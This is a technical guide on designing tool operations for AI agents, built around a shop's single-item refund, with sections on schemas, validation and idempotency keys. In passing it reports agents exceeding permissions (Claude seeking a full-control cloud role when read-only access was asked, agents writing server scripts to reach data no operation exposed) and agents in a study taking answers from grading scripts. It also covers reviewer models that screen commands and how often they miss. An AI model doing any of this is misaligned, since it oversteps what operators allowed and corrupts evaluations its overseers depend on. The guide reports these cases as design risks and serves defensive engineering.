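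Reading can do damage as well. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026), the software consultancy Evil Martians describes an assistant it built that could read an application's database but not change it. Until the developers made its database access follow the application's own permissions, the assistant could still return peer review scores, which can't be taken back once a colleague has seen them.

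Cost is the other argument for improvising. A shop that sells one broken mug a year would spend far more on writing and maintaining `refund_order_item` than on having an employee press the refund button once. For such rare needs, WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large websites, gives agents a general operation called `execute`, which runs a custom request when no dedicated operation covers the task. The agent can use a second operation, `search`, to look up what is possible. WordPress VIP hides dedicated operations from users who lack permission for them, but always shows these two. Since `execute` can change data as well as read it, the application has to check each custom request as strictly as a dedicated call.

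## Deciding whether to build the operation

A shop's developers may not know that an operation is missing. When the AI support agent only tells a customer that it cannot refund a mug, it makes no call, so no error appears in the logs. The developers have to find the missing operation some other way before they can decide whether to build it.

### How developers learn what is missing

Failed calls are the easiest evidence of a missing operation to collect because the host already has them. The agent may call `cancel_order` with an `item_id` that the schema doesn't allow, or call `refund_order_item` before anyone has written it. The name and values in each call show roughly what the agent was trying to do. Customers' requests are another source, especially in conversations that the agent hands to an employee. Developers should count conversations rather than calls, so that three attempts to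 help one customer aren't mistaken for requests from three customers.

Some companies also give agents a way to report a gap. Sanity, which makes software for managing content, offers a `give_feedback` operation. Johnsen writes in *How to get product feedback from agents* that agents had made three million calls to Sanity's MCP server since December 2025. The company could see which calls failed, but not what agents had looked for and not found. The only required field is a message of up to 2,000 characters. The agent can also choose a category, such as `missing_capability`, and a severity, where "high" means it was blocked and "medium" means it found a workaround. A shop should probably read the "medium" reports first, because those agents may already be cancelling whole orders as a workaround.

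Agents also need to know when to use such an operation. Sanity mentions it in the list of operations, in the instructions that open each session, and in the text of unexpected errors. A missing operation often causes no error, so the opening instructions matter most for this purpose.

Analytics services for MCP servers now offer the same feature. According to PostHog's *MCP missing capability reports*, each report records the agent's description of what it needed, the client, the person and the time. MCPcat's *Report missing tools* describes a version that is on by default and marks the sessions in which an agent reported a gap. But an agent that silently skips the refund is unlikely to file a report, so an empty list of reports is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

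Sanity has a second source that doesn't depend on the agent noticing a problem. Every operation on its server has an optional `intent` field for the goal behind the call, and agents fill it in on 88% of calls. When Sanity grouped the answers, it was surprised that agents mostly edited content and did less developer work than it had expected. Medusa's *two things every mcp author should add* explains that the e-commerce software maker added a similar field because agents don't report every difficulty they get past.

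A report still doesn't show where the gap is. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, lists seven places it can be. These include the underlying software, which may lack the feature, and its API, which may not offer a feature the software has. The wrapper, the layer that presents the API to agents as operations, may leave out the whole feature or just one field. The agent may also misread a correct result. For the mug, the location largely determines how much the developers have to build. If the refund button on the staff screen already uses an API, they only have to write a small operation that calls it, but if the shop's software cannot refund a single item, they have to build the refund itself.

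Missing fields are easy to overlook, so they deserve a separate check. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests, through an open-source MCP server with 83 operations. For 210 of the 330 tasks, no operation did what the task required. On the other 120, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 24.2% of the time. Bechard and colleagues attribute much of this low success rate to narrow schemas, such as an operation for creating an incident that accepts a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens. Adding a field to an existing operation is often enough, and it doesn't lengthen the list of operations.

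### Soundslice, Beads and the limits of demand

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into playable notation. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the uploads in its error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text, which Soundslice had never supported. He couldn't explain the uploads for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to import tablature into Soundslice to hear it played (Holovaty, 2025, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*).

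The company considered disclaimers but instead built the importer, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software he expected to write that year, and changed the text on its site to mention it. He was happy to help people but felt that the company's "hand was forced in a weird way", and he wondered whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation. ChatGPT had been wrong about the software, but the people who uploaded the screenshots did want to hear their music, and a bad import does them little harm.

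Steve Yegge, a software engineer, deliberately adds commands and options that his agents wrongly assume exist. He makes Beads, a program in which coding agents keep track of their tasks. His agents kept describing new tasks with the option `--body`, which failed because Beads called it `--description`. Yegge explains in *Six New Tips for Better Coding With Agents* that they had learned `--body` from GitHub's command-line program, so he had it added as an alias and the error went away. When an agent guesses wrong in this way, he asks it how it expected the command to work. After four months, Beads had more than 100 subcommands. Yegge writes in *Software Survival 3.0* that he "made their hallucinations real" until nearly every guess was correct.

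An alias is safe to add because it gives the agent another name for something it could already do. For the same reason, the shop could accept `order_number` as well as `order_id`. A new effect needs a separate decision, because attackers can use models' guesses to decide what to build as reliably as developers can. Yegge says he got the idea of building what models guess from attackers who register web addresses that models tend to invent, then fill them with harmful files for the next model that guesses the address.

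There are also more ordinary reasons why the number of times agents attempt an action is a poor guide to whether it should be permitted. Agents attempt refunds for customers who aren't owed money, and those customers may be more persistent than the ones with a broken mug. Agents also try to get more access than a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. A developer who counted such attempts and built the most common one would have built the wrong thing. Whoever is responsible for the money or the data decides which operations to permit, and a count can help decide which of those to build first.

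### The options

If the shop is willing to refund single items, a dedicated operation is one of several ways to do it.

- **A person does it.** An employee presses the refund button, which needs no new code and allows for judgment.
- **The shop refuses it.** The agent tells the customer that the shop doesn't offer such refunds, or doesn't offer them through the agent. This is a policy, so someone has to write it down.
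- **The agent uses a general-purpose tool in isolation.** It gets a shell on a machine that has a copy of the data and no connection to anything else.
- **The agent drives the user interface.** It presses the same button in a browser.
- **The developers build a dedicated operation.** The agent calls `refund_order_item`.

Isolation suits tasks whose results someone can check before using them. It doesn't work for the refund itself, because the $18 has to reach the customer's bank.

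Having the agent operate the user interface is attractive because employees can already take the action there. Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, compared this approach with others on 729 tasks across three business platforms. One agent used the platform's MCP server, another used a browser, and a third used a terminal for sending requests to the platform's API. They also gave two of the models a single generic operation, `api_call`, which sends any request to the API with the credential already attached.

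| What the agent had | Claude Sonnet 4.6: success | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6: success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server's operations | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One generic API operation | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

Agents using a browser did about as well as agents using a terminal but cost several times as much, because the model has to process a description of each page. The browser was better for a few features tied to it. For example, an administrator on ServiceNow can act as another user in two clicks, but none of the terminal agents managed it. If a shop's order system has no API, a browser may be the only way to automate anything, but a login that lets the agent issue refunds probably lets it take the system's other actions too.

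Surprisingly, the generic operation closed nearly all of the gap between the MCP servers' operations and the terminal, even though it has no shell or files. This suggests that most of the terminal's advantage came from its ability to send any request, and that the MCP servers did badly mainly because their operations covered too little or were too narrow. Bechard and colleagues used the servers unmodified and acknowledge that better ones could narrow the gap.

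These results measure capability and cost. The automatic checks confirmed that the requested change had happened but didn't look for other changes, although a separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended ones. Nobody in the tests was trying to trick the agent, and Bechard and colleagues don't consider their results evidence that such agents are ready to work unsupervised on live systems. An agent that can refund $18 through `api_call` can also use it to refund $80 or to refund a thousand orders in a row.

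When developers choose to refuse an action or leave it to a person, leaving the operation off the list may not prevent the agent from taking the action. This happened in the PocketOS case and on 12 ServiceNow tasks in the study, where no operation gave access to the data the agent needed. On the ServiceNow tasks, the agent used an operation it did have to create a script on the server, then ran the script to get the data, which made the action harder to audit.

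### Operations that an agent drafts

Coding agents have made dedicated operations easier to write, and some companies now let agents do most of that work. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, gives agents an operation called `vent` for complaints about its MCP server. In the process described in its *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026), one agent reads the complaint, finds the relevant code and writes a plan. Another decides whether the problem needs a human decision and, if not, writes the change. A further step tests the change against a real LaunchDarkly project set aside for testing, compares the result with the API's own response and attaches a screen recording. A person then reviews the change and merges it. In about a week, this process produced more than 100 tickets and code changes, including new operations.

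*ToolSmith* is a research system that automates the choice between reusing and building as well. *ToolSmith* (2026) collects gaps from records of agents' runs and compares the text of each gap with the description of every existing tool:

ρ(g) = maxₜ cos(v(g), v(dₜ))

Here g is the text of the gap, dₜ is the description of tool t, and v turns a text into a list of word weights, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The cosine is high when two texts share many of their heavily weighted words. If ρ is above a threshold, the system treats the gap as covered. Otherwise a model writes a new tool in Python, which the system admits only after it passes a set of checks.

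*ToolSmith* compares words only to spot obvious duplicates among tools for searching or reading images, and the method is good enough for that. In the shop, it could cause a serious error. "Refund one item in an order" shares the words "refund" and "order" with a description of `cancel_order` such as "cancels an order and refunds the customer". The system might therefore treat `cancel_order` as the operation the agent needs, even though the $62 difference between the two is the problem to be solved. A person should make this comparison for any operation that moves money.

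Drafts can also contain flaws that don't matter until someone reuses the draft. In an example from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent writes a tool that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The tool only tests whether the address ends with the domain's name, so "notexample.com" passes as part of "example.com". When a later task uses the tool to decide where to redirect visitors, an attacker could exploit the flaw by registering a name that passes.

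Review before release should catch such things, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that review alone is not enough. A reviewer who relies on the same plan and tests as the agent that wrote the code can miss the same mistakes. If the agent assumed that a customer always gets back an item's list price, its tests will probably rest on the same assumption, and a customer who bought the mug at a discount will get too much back. The paper recommends treating such code as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise, and releasing it in stages with a way to undo the release. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that new tools can make an agent more brittle unless someone validates and documents them and makes sure the agent still picks the right one.

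Another risk is that an agent writes the operation before anyone has decided to add it. LaunchDarkly's reviewer sees a finished, tested change with a video of it working, which makes a strong case for merging it but doesn't show whether agents should have the operation. Customers can also influence what an agent reports, so a stranger who persuades a support agent to report that it lacks a "refund without receipt" operation might get one drafted. A shop would do better to decide whether it wants the operation before any agent writes it.

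### A shell or a dedicated operation

Developers disagree most about whether a capable agent needs many dedicated operations. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommended starting with general tools that Claude knows well, such as a shell, and moving an action into a dedicated tool when there is a particular reason to. A shell command reaches the host as a line of text, in the same form whether it lists files or deletes them. A dedicated tool gives the host a named action with separate fields that it can check, block, display or record. *Agent Design Patterns*, guidance for developers who build on Claude, uses email as an example. The host can easily hold a call to `send_email` until the user confirms it, but it is much harder to recognize the same email in a shell command that sends a web request.

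Anthropic gives three reasons for a dedicated tool. The action may need a security boundary, and Anthropic suggests considering how hard the action is to reverse when deciding this. The action may need to appear to the user in a particular way. Or the developers may want a record with structured values that they can search and replay.

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) has a good example of display. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wanted Claude to ask users multiple-choice questions. They first added the questions to the tool Claude uses to present a plan, but this confused the model. They then asked Claude to write questions in a fixed text format, but it sometimes dropped options or added sentences. Finally, they built a dedicated tool that opens a dialog and pauses the agent until the user answers, and this worked well.

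Even so, Claude Code had only about 20 tools, and its developers say the bar for adding another is high because each one gives the model one more option to consider. Tools also go out of date. Claude Code once had a to-do list tool, with regular reminders to check the list. Because of the reminders, newer models stuck to the list even when they should have changed course, so the developers replaced the tool. When Claude couldn't answer questions about Claude Code itself, the developers avoided adding a tool by giving the job to a separate agent that searches the documentation.

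Five months later, the engineer Philipp Schmid (2026) went further in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, removing every tool from his own coding agent except a shell and an image viewer. On the same coding tasks, a shell-centered setup did as well as or better than one with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, though he gives no figures. He had argued for separate tools a few months earlier. He thinks that models have since become much better at writing small programs on the spot, and that hosts now provide the protections that had made separate tools useful, such as cutting off overlong output.

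Schmid and Anthropic are partly answering different questions. Schmid measured whether the agent completes coding tasks, which mostly means changing files that a developer can inspect and restore. Anthropic asked which actions somebody needs to stop, see or record. Their advice is largely compatible, since Anthropic also starts with a shell, and Schmid wants rules about destructive actions and network access kept outside the model. He also keeps dedicated tools where they offer a better interface, as with a browser.

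In one of Schmid's examples, the model writes a script that renames a variable in four files. The script first counts how often the old text occurs and stops if the number is wrong. This check is sensible, and a dedicated editing tool might do no better. But the model chose to write it and could leave it out next time, whereas a check inside a dedicated operation runs on every call. Schmid's comparison can't settle how much that difference matters, because it matters far more for a refund than for a renamed variable.

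Some disagreement remains, because the shell's advantage isn't limited to code. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 office tasks with different sets of tools. A shell alone beat a catalog of dedicated tools by 24.6 points on tasks in a simulated software company, and by 6.2 points on work in banking, consulting and law. Neither adding the catalog to the shell nor encouraging the agents to write and keep their own tools brought a detectable improvement. The agents wrote 75 tools and reused only 42 of them in later tasks.

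The same study shows why a company might still want the catalog. During development, agents with a shell found the grading scripts in a public code repository and took the answers from them. Others read the files that controlled their simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked both routes before the runs they report. They recommend a shell when a company can isolate it, and programs restricted to a fixed catalog when security or compliance rules require one.

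Bechard and colleagues think even sensitive actions may not need dedicated tools if the agent runs in an environment with the right controls. They regard the credential as the control that matters most, since banning some shell commands does little while the agent can still send any request. They propose keeping the credential in a proxy, a program between the agent and the platform that attaches the credential to each request and can block or record it, though their own test setup didn't do this. The idea is good, but to handle a refund for the mug, the proxy would have to recognize the refund among all other requests, read the item and the amount, and compare them with the order. Developers who added those checks would have written most of `refund_order_item` inside the proxy.

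### A second model as a reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each shell command that could do damage and decides whether to let it run. Anthropic argues for dedicated tools, but its *Agent Harness Design* says auto mode can limit the need for them in tasks where users trust the general direction. It adds that some high-stakes actions may still deserve their own tools. Auto mode was experimental when Anthropic wrote this, but it became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

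The evidence for auto mode is mostly evidence that people review requests poorly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful in a practice environment than they would be with their own files. But ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so they may not be reading them closely either.

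The reviewer does worse on commands from an overeager agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison is more skeptical and prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules, because a model's verdict can vary between runs.

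The reviewing model also poses a problem for a shop, because it judges commands against what the user asked for. In Claude Code, the user is usually entitled to make decisions about the project. A support agent's user is a customer, who can ask for a refund but can't authorize one, so a reviewer that looked for the customer's consent could approve refunds the shop wouldn't allow. The shop could give the reviewer its refund policy instead, but a fixed check on the item and the amount would take less computation and avoid misreadings.

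### A rule for deciding

The shop can combine all this into four questions, in this order:

1. Does the shop want an agent to do this at all? If not, it refuses, however often agents try.
2. Can someone discard a mistake before it affects anyone, and is there no need for a detailed record? Then a general-purpose tool in isolation is enough.
3. Would a mistake do serious harm that nobody can reverse? Then a person does it, or at least approves every call.
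4. For everything else, does the saving cover the cost of building and upkeep? If so, the developers build the operation. If not, an employee keeps doing the work.

Driving the user interface is a stopgap for cases where the answer to the last question is yes but the software has no API.

The last question needs some arithmetic. Building pays if

n(h − a) > m + b/t

where n is the number of requests a month, h is what it costs when a person handles one, and a is what each still costs once the operation exists, including occasional approvals and wrong refunds. On the other side, m is the monthly upkeep, b is the cost of building and t is the number of months the shop expects to use the operation.

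Suppose the shop gets 40 requests a month for single-item refunds, and each takes $3 of an employee's time, which the operation would cut to $0.50. The shop would save $100 a month. If building the operation costs $1,200, spread over two years, and upkeep is $30 a month, the operation costs $80 a month, so it is worth building. It wouldn't be worth building for fewer than 32 requests a month. If a coding agent's draft cuts the building cost to $480, that threshold falls to 20, but upkeep and wrong refunds still cost the same.

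Upkeep is easy to underestimate because every new operation makes the list of operations longer. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, keeps its list short by designing flexible operations that cover several uses and by making specialized groups of them optional. But users then have to know in advance which optional groups their agent will need. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the GitLab server switched off its operations for project milestones by default, so the agent couldn't use them.

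Applied to three requests that the shop's agents might receive, the rule gives three different answers:

| | Refund one item | Summarize a log | Delete a customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 40 a month | Daily, with a different question each time | A few a year |
| Reversibility | Partial, as the shop would have to ask for the money back | Complete, as someone can discard the summary | None once the data is gone |
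| Harm from a mistake | Up to the price of the item, if the operation enforces that limit | A misleading summary | A customer loses their order history and warranties |
| Need for a record | Yes, for the accounts | Little | Yes, including who asked and how the shop knew it was them |
| Upkeep of a dedicated operation | Moderate | High, as each new question might need a new field | High for so few uses |
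| Decision | Build `refund_order_item` | Use a shell in isolation | Leave it to an employee |

Analyzing the log is the kind of task that Schmid's shell does very well. In one of his examples, the agent must find the failing parts of a service in compressed logs that are too large for the model to read. It writes a program that loads them into a temporary database, matches requests with errors and returns five short records. No developer could have predicted that exact combination of steps. The shop should copy the log, remove passwords and customers' details from the copy, and then give it to the agent on a machine without network access.

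Account deletion is the hardest of the three to decide because the criteria conflict. Deletion is irreversible and needs a record, which by Anthropic's criteria makes it a natural candidate for a dedicated tool. But if a shop gets only a few requests a year, an employee can handle them all, with the agent collecting each request and passing it on. The formula doesn't help here because nobody can reliably estimate a for an error that is very rare and very damaging. A shop with hundreds of deletions a month might well build the operation, with a person approving each call and a delay before the data is deleted. The agent should not be able to delete an account through a shell or the staff screen at either shop.

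## Writing the specification of a new operation

Before the shop's developers write any code for `refund_order_item`, they need a specification with ten parts: the purpose (including when not to use the operation), name, input schema, preconditions, effects, result, possible errors, limits, reversal and version. Anything that should affect the model's choices has to go in the name, the input schema or the accompanying description, and the application has to enforce the rest.

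Two guides are useful here. Anthropic wrote one after repeatedly testing and revising its own internal tools. The other, *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), collects advice for applications that agents reach over the web. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has little formal standing. Gaikwad posted it as an individual in June 2026, no IETF working group has adopted it, and it expires on January 1, 2027. It defines no protocol, and it mentions measurements without giving figures. Much of its advice is ordinary good practice, but it explains why that practice matters more when the caller is an agent.

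### Purpose, name and size

According to Gaikwad, an agent picks the operation whose description most resembles its goal, so two similar descriptions lead to wrong choices. The shop has this problem because `cancel_order` also returns money. A description should therefore include when not to use an operation as well as when to use it. One of Gaikwad's examples renames `updateUser`, which had the summary "Updates a user", to `updateUserEmailAddress`. The new description limits the operation to email addresses, points to another operation for other changes, and mentions that the user will get a verification email.

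Anthropic suggests writing a description as if for a new employee and spelling out what the team takes for granted. The shop's could read:

> Refund one item in an order to the customer's original payment method. The rest of the order stays as it is. Use this when an item arrived broken, never arrived or was the wrong item. Do not use it when the customer has changed their mind (use start_return) or wants to cancel an order that has not shipped (use cancel_order). If no reason fits, hand the case to an employee. A refund sends the customer an email, and the shop cannot take the money back by itself. The call only previews the refund unless you set execute to true.

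The new operation's description starts with the most important information because an agent may not read all of it. The developers should also state in the description of `cancel_order` that single-item refunds go through the new operation.

Even a reasonable description can have odd effects. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its searches, which biased the results until Anthropic improved the tool's description. Problems like this are hard to find by rereading the description, so someone has to look at the calls that agents make.

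Model Context Protocol recommends that names be unique within a server, have 1 to 128 characters, and use only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Two servers can still each offer a `search`, so a host that connects to both needs a way to distinguish them, such as a prefix. Gaikwad suggests that applications with many operations put the object first, as in `order_item_refund`, so that related names start alike, but adds that the effect varies by model. Anthropic also found that the effect varied by model when it compared prefixes with suffixes for grouping its tools. The shop has few operations, so it probably gains more from a name that follows the pattern of `cancel_order`.

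Deciding how much one operation should do is harder. Anthropic warns against turning every existing function of an application into a tool, and recommends fewer tools that each handle a whole task. For example, one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it can replace separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. At the shop, separate tools would look up the payment, return the money, mark the item as refunded and email the customer. An agent would have to call all four in the right order, and if it stopped after the second, the customer would have the money but the order would still show the mug as not refunded. With a single operation, the developers can handle that case in code.

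An operation can also do too much. `cancel_order` does more than a broken mug calls for. A `resolve_complaint` operation that chose between a refund, a replacement and a voucher would be worse, because an employee approving the call wouldn't know which one the customer would get. Gaikwad recommends combining steps only when they are common, safe and well-bounded, and keeping partial failures visible.

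### The input schema

The name and input schema look like this in MCP's format:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order_item",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "additionalProperties": false,
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "amount_cents",
                 "reason", "order_version", "idempotency_key"],
    "properties": {
      "order_id":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ord_[0-9]{4}$" },
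      "item_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^item_[0-9]{4}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
      "reason":    { "enum": ["arrived_broken", "never_arrived", "wrong_item"] },
      "order_version":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "idempotency_key": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f-]{36}$" },
      "execute":   { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
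    }
  }
}
```

This definition uses JSON Schema, which allows extra fields unless the developer forbids them. Gaikwad recommends setting `additionalProperties` to false. Otherwise, an agent could make up a `refund_shipping` field and then tell the customer that the shop has refunded the shipping.

The list deliberately includes only the three reasons the operation exists for. Under the operation's description, the agent refers every other case to an employee, so it doesn't need to pick a false reason as it did with `cancel_order`.

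The application can look up what the customer paid, but it still requires `amount_cents` so that it can compare the agent's figure with its own and refuse the call if they differ. This catches an agent that has just promised the customer $20, the mug's current list price, when the customer paid $18. The parameter name includes the unit to avoid ambiguity, which is also why Anthropic prefers `user_id` to `user`. An agent might still think in dollars and send 18. The schema would accept that as a valid integer, but the application would refuse the call because 18 doesn't match 1800.

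An application also shouldn't require an identifier that the agent can't get. The operation for looking up orders therefore has to return each item's `item_id` and the order's current version number. In this shop every physical item has its own `item_id`, so an order of two mugs contains two items and the schema doesn't need a quantity field.

In the 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), schemas follow JSON Schema 2020-12 unless they name another edition. An input schema must still describe an object, but it can now include alternatives and conditions. For example, the shop could require a `received_item` field only when the reason is `wrong_item`.

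A schema can also refer to a definition stored elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software to fetch such definitions from the network automatically, and recommends rejecting a schema that can't be checked because a definition is missing. If software fetched definitions automatically, somebody could change one after a reviewer had approved the schema, or use the reference to make the host contact a machine inside a company's network. The *Overview* also recommends limits on how deeply schemas nest and how long a check may take, since a malicious schema could overload the program that checks it. These rules mainly protect hosts from other people's servers. The shop can satisfy them by keeping the whole definition in one place.

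MCP can also copy chosen fields into the headers of a web request, where a proxy can read them without opening the rest of the message. These fields can be integers but not decimal numbers, which is another reason to express amounts in cents. For example, a proxy could then block every refund above $50 by reading one header.

### The other parts of the definition

| Part | `refund_order_item` |
|---|---|
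| Preconditions | The shop has shipped the order. The order contains the item, the amount is what the customer paid for it, and nobody has refunded it. The order has not changed since the agent read it. |
| Effects | The payment service returns the money. The application marks the item as refunded, raises the order's version number by one and emails the customer. The stock count stays the same. |
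| Result | Status ("preview" or "refunded"), refund number, item name, amount, currency, new version number of the order |
| Possible errors | Invalid field, item not in order, wrong amount, not shipped, already refunded, order changed, same request still running, key already used for another request, limit reached, payment service unavailable |
| Limits | $100 per refund and 10 refunds a day across all conversations |
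| Reversal | None through the agent. An employee would have to ask the customer to pay again. |
| Version | 1.0 |

The specification lists the stock count among the effects because a developer who copied code from `cancel_order` could easily copy its stock error too, and listing the count gives a tester something to check.

The result contains the item's name as well as its identifier. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer mistakes in retrieval tasks when its tools returned readable names instead of long random identifiers. Gaikwad says an amount of money should also come with its currency. Under MCP, the shop can publish a schema for the result too. The server's results must then conform to that schema, and hosts should check that they do.

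Each error needs its own code because the agent should respond to each one differently. It can correct a wrong amount and wait for a request that is still running, but it should not retry when somebody has already refunded the item.

MCP requires servers to limit how often callers can use an operation. The shop expects about 40 single-item refunds a month, so a limit of 10 a day leaves room for extra refunds during a week of warehouse problems. If an agent wrongly issued every refund it could, the shop would lose at most $1,000 a day. The limits apply to every caller. The shop needs separate authorization rules to determine whether a particular agent may refund a particular order.

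The version number tracks later changes to the specification. A model uses the description each time it plans a step, so changing the text can change the agent's behavior. Gaikwad advises against changing what an operation means while keeping its name. If the shop decides to pay refunds as store credit, it should add an operation for that, or at least an optional field, because agents and hosts that already have the definition of `refund_order_item` will use it to return money. Adding an optional field is usually harmless, but removing a field or making an optional one required breaks existing callers. A program can catch many breaking changes by comparing each new schema with the last one. MCP's definition of a tool has no version field, so the shop has to record the number elsewhere, for example in `_meta`, which holds a developer's own data.

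### Three layers of validation

Validation means checking a call's form, its meaning and the current state before the call takes effect. The schema is used to check the form, which includes types, ranges and allowed values. Checking the meaning shows whether the values fit together. For a refund, this includes whether the order contains the item. Checking the current state shows what has already happened to the order, such as whether somebody has already refunded the item.

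Suppose the agent sends this call for the mug:

```json
{
  "order_id": "ord_5127",
  "item_id": "item_0342",
  "amount_cents": 1800,
  "reason": "arrived_broken",
  "order_version": 7,
  "idempotency_key": "3f6c1b52-9a0e-4d27-8c41-5be07a2d916f",
  "execute": true
}
```

The table compares it with three calls that the application should reject.

| Call | Form | Meaning | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
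| The call above | Passes | Passes | Passes, and the customer gets $18 |
| The same, but with "$18" as the amount | Fails, because the amount is text and not an integer | – | – |
| The same, but with `item_0355`, an $18 candle from another customer's order | Passes | Fails, because the order doesn't contain the candle | – |
| The same as the first, but an employee refunded the mug ten minutes ago | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the mug is already refunded |

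The schema check rejects only the "$18". The last call can be identical to the valid one, and because the check uses only the text of the call, it cannot accept that text at one time and reject it later.

A schema could reject the candle if it listed the items in each order, but the shop would have to update it with every sale. The server also can't tailor the schema to the order the agent has just looked up, because MCP forbids changing the list of operations as a side effect of other requests. It makes sense to put this check in the application's code, next to the order data.

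MCP requires servers to validate all inputs. A host can also check the form of the inputs first, to avoid sending a request that would be rejected, but the application should repeat the check because some requests may not have gone through a host that does this.

### A retry that pays twice

The check of current state has a weakness. Suppose the developers' first version marks the mug as refunded only once the payment service confirms the payment. On a slow day, this happens:

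1. At 10:00:00 the agent calls `refund_order_item`. All checks pass, and the application asks the payment service to return $18.
2. At 10:00:30 the host stops waiting and reports a timeout to the agent. The payment service is slow but still working.
3. At 10:00:35 the agent calls again. The order still shows an unrefunded mug, so all checks pass again and the application asks for another $18.
4. By 10:00:50 the payment service has completed both requests, and the customer has $36 for an $18 mug.

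The agent did nothing unreasonable. As Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, point out, a caller whose request times out doesn't know whether it took effect or whether repeating it is safe. They propose a standard way to send an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. The caller creates a unique key for each new request and sends the same key when repeating it. The application remembers the keys it has received and responds accordingly:

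| What the application receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A new key | Processes the request normally |
| A known key while the first request is still running | Answers with a conflict error (status code 409) and does nothing else |
| A known key after the first request has finished | Returns a result consistent with the completed request, without running it again |
| A known key with different contents | Rejects the request (status code 422) |

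With a key, the second call at 10:00:35 gets the conflict error. If the agent tries again a minute later, it gets the result of the first call, a refund of $18.

Unlike Gaikwad's draft, this one belongs to an IETF working group and is meant to become a standard, but the version of October 22, 2026 is still a draft. Jena and colleagues list Stripe, Adyen and PayPal among the payment companies that already accept such keys, under various names. The shop should also send a key with its requests to the payment service, because its application can time out while waiting for that service, just as the agent can while waiting for the application.

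The key works only if the application stores it before contacting the payment service and looks it up before checking the order's state. After the first refund, the mug is marked as refunded and the order has a new version number. If the application checked those first, it would reject the repeated call, and the agent might tell the customer that the shop had refused a refund the customer had already received.

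Jena and colleagues let the application compare either the whole request or selected fields. The shop should compare only the order, item, amount and reason, because an agent may reread the order before it tries again and then send version 8 instead of version 7. A comparison of the whole request would treat this as a misused key.

The application must also store only settled results, and Gaikwad warns that a temporary server error is not one. If the payment service is down for a minute and the application stores the resulting error under the key, every later attempt with that key will fail too. But when a request to the payment service times out, the application can't discard the key, because the payment may have gone through. It should send the request again with the same payment key.

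Keys usually expire, and Jena and colleagues want the application's owner to publish when they do. If a customer comes back after a key has expired, the system treats a repeated call as new, and only the check of current state can prevent a second payment.

With agents, it's less obvious who should create the key. MCP's request identifiers won't work as keys. If the connection breaks during a call, Model Context Protocol requires the client to send it again as a new request with a new identifier, so the application would treat the two requests as unrelated. The model can write the key and copy it from the earlier call when it tries again. This will often work, but the model may make up a new key if the earlier call is no longer in its context or another agent has taken over the case. It could also copy an example key from the documentation. If the shop runs the host, it is better for the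 host to create and store the keys. An attacker could also use guessable keys to retrieve other customers' results. Jena and colleagues recommend long random keys, which the application should combine with something that identifies the caller.

A simpler way to prevent this particular accident is for the application to mark the mug as "refund in progress" before it contacts the payment service, and to make the check and the mark a single step in the database. The second call would then fail the check of current state. The developers should do this anyway, since two agents with different keys might try to refund the same mug. But this method works only because nobody should refund a mug twice. If the shop also had an operation that gave a $5 credit for a late delivery, a customer with two late deliveries could properly receive two credits. The key would distinguish the second credit from a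 repeat of the first.

### Orders that change in the meantime

An agent often reads an order several minutes before it acts. In that time, an employee who has seen the same complaint might send the customer a new mug. A refund call would still pass every check so far, because nobody has refunded the original mug, the order still contains it and the amount is right. The customer would then get both a new mug and $18. The developers had not thought of replacements when they wrote the preconditions.

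The `order_version` field catches changes that nobody thought of. The application raises the version number whenever anything about the order changes, and the agent sends the number it saw when it read the order. If the agent sends 7 and the order is now at 8, the application rejects the request and the agent has to read the order again, when it would see the replacement.

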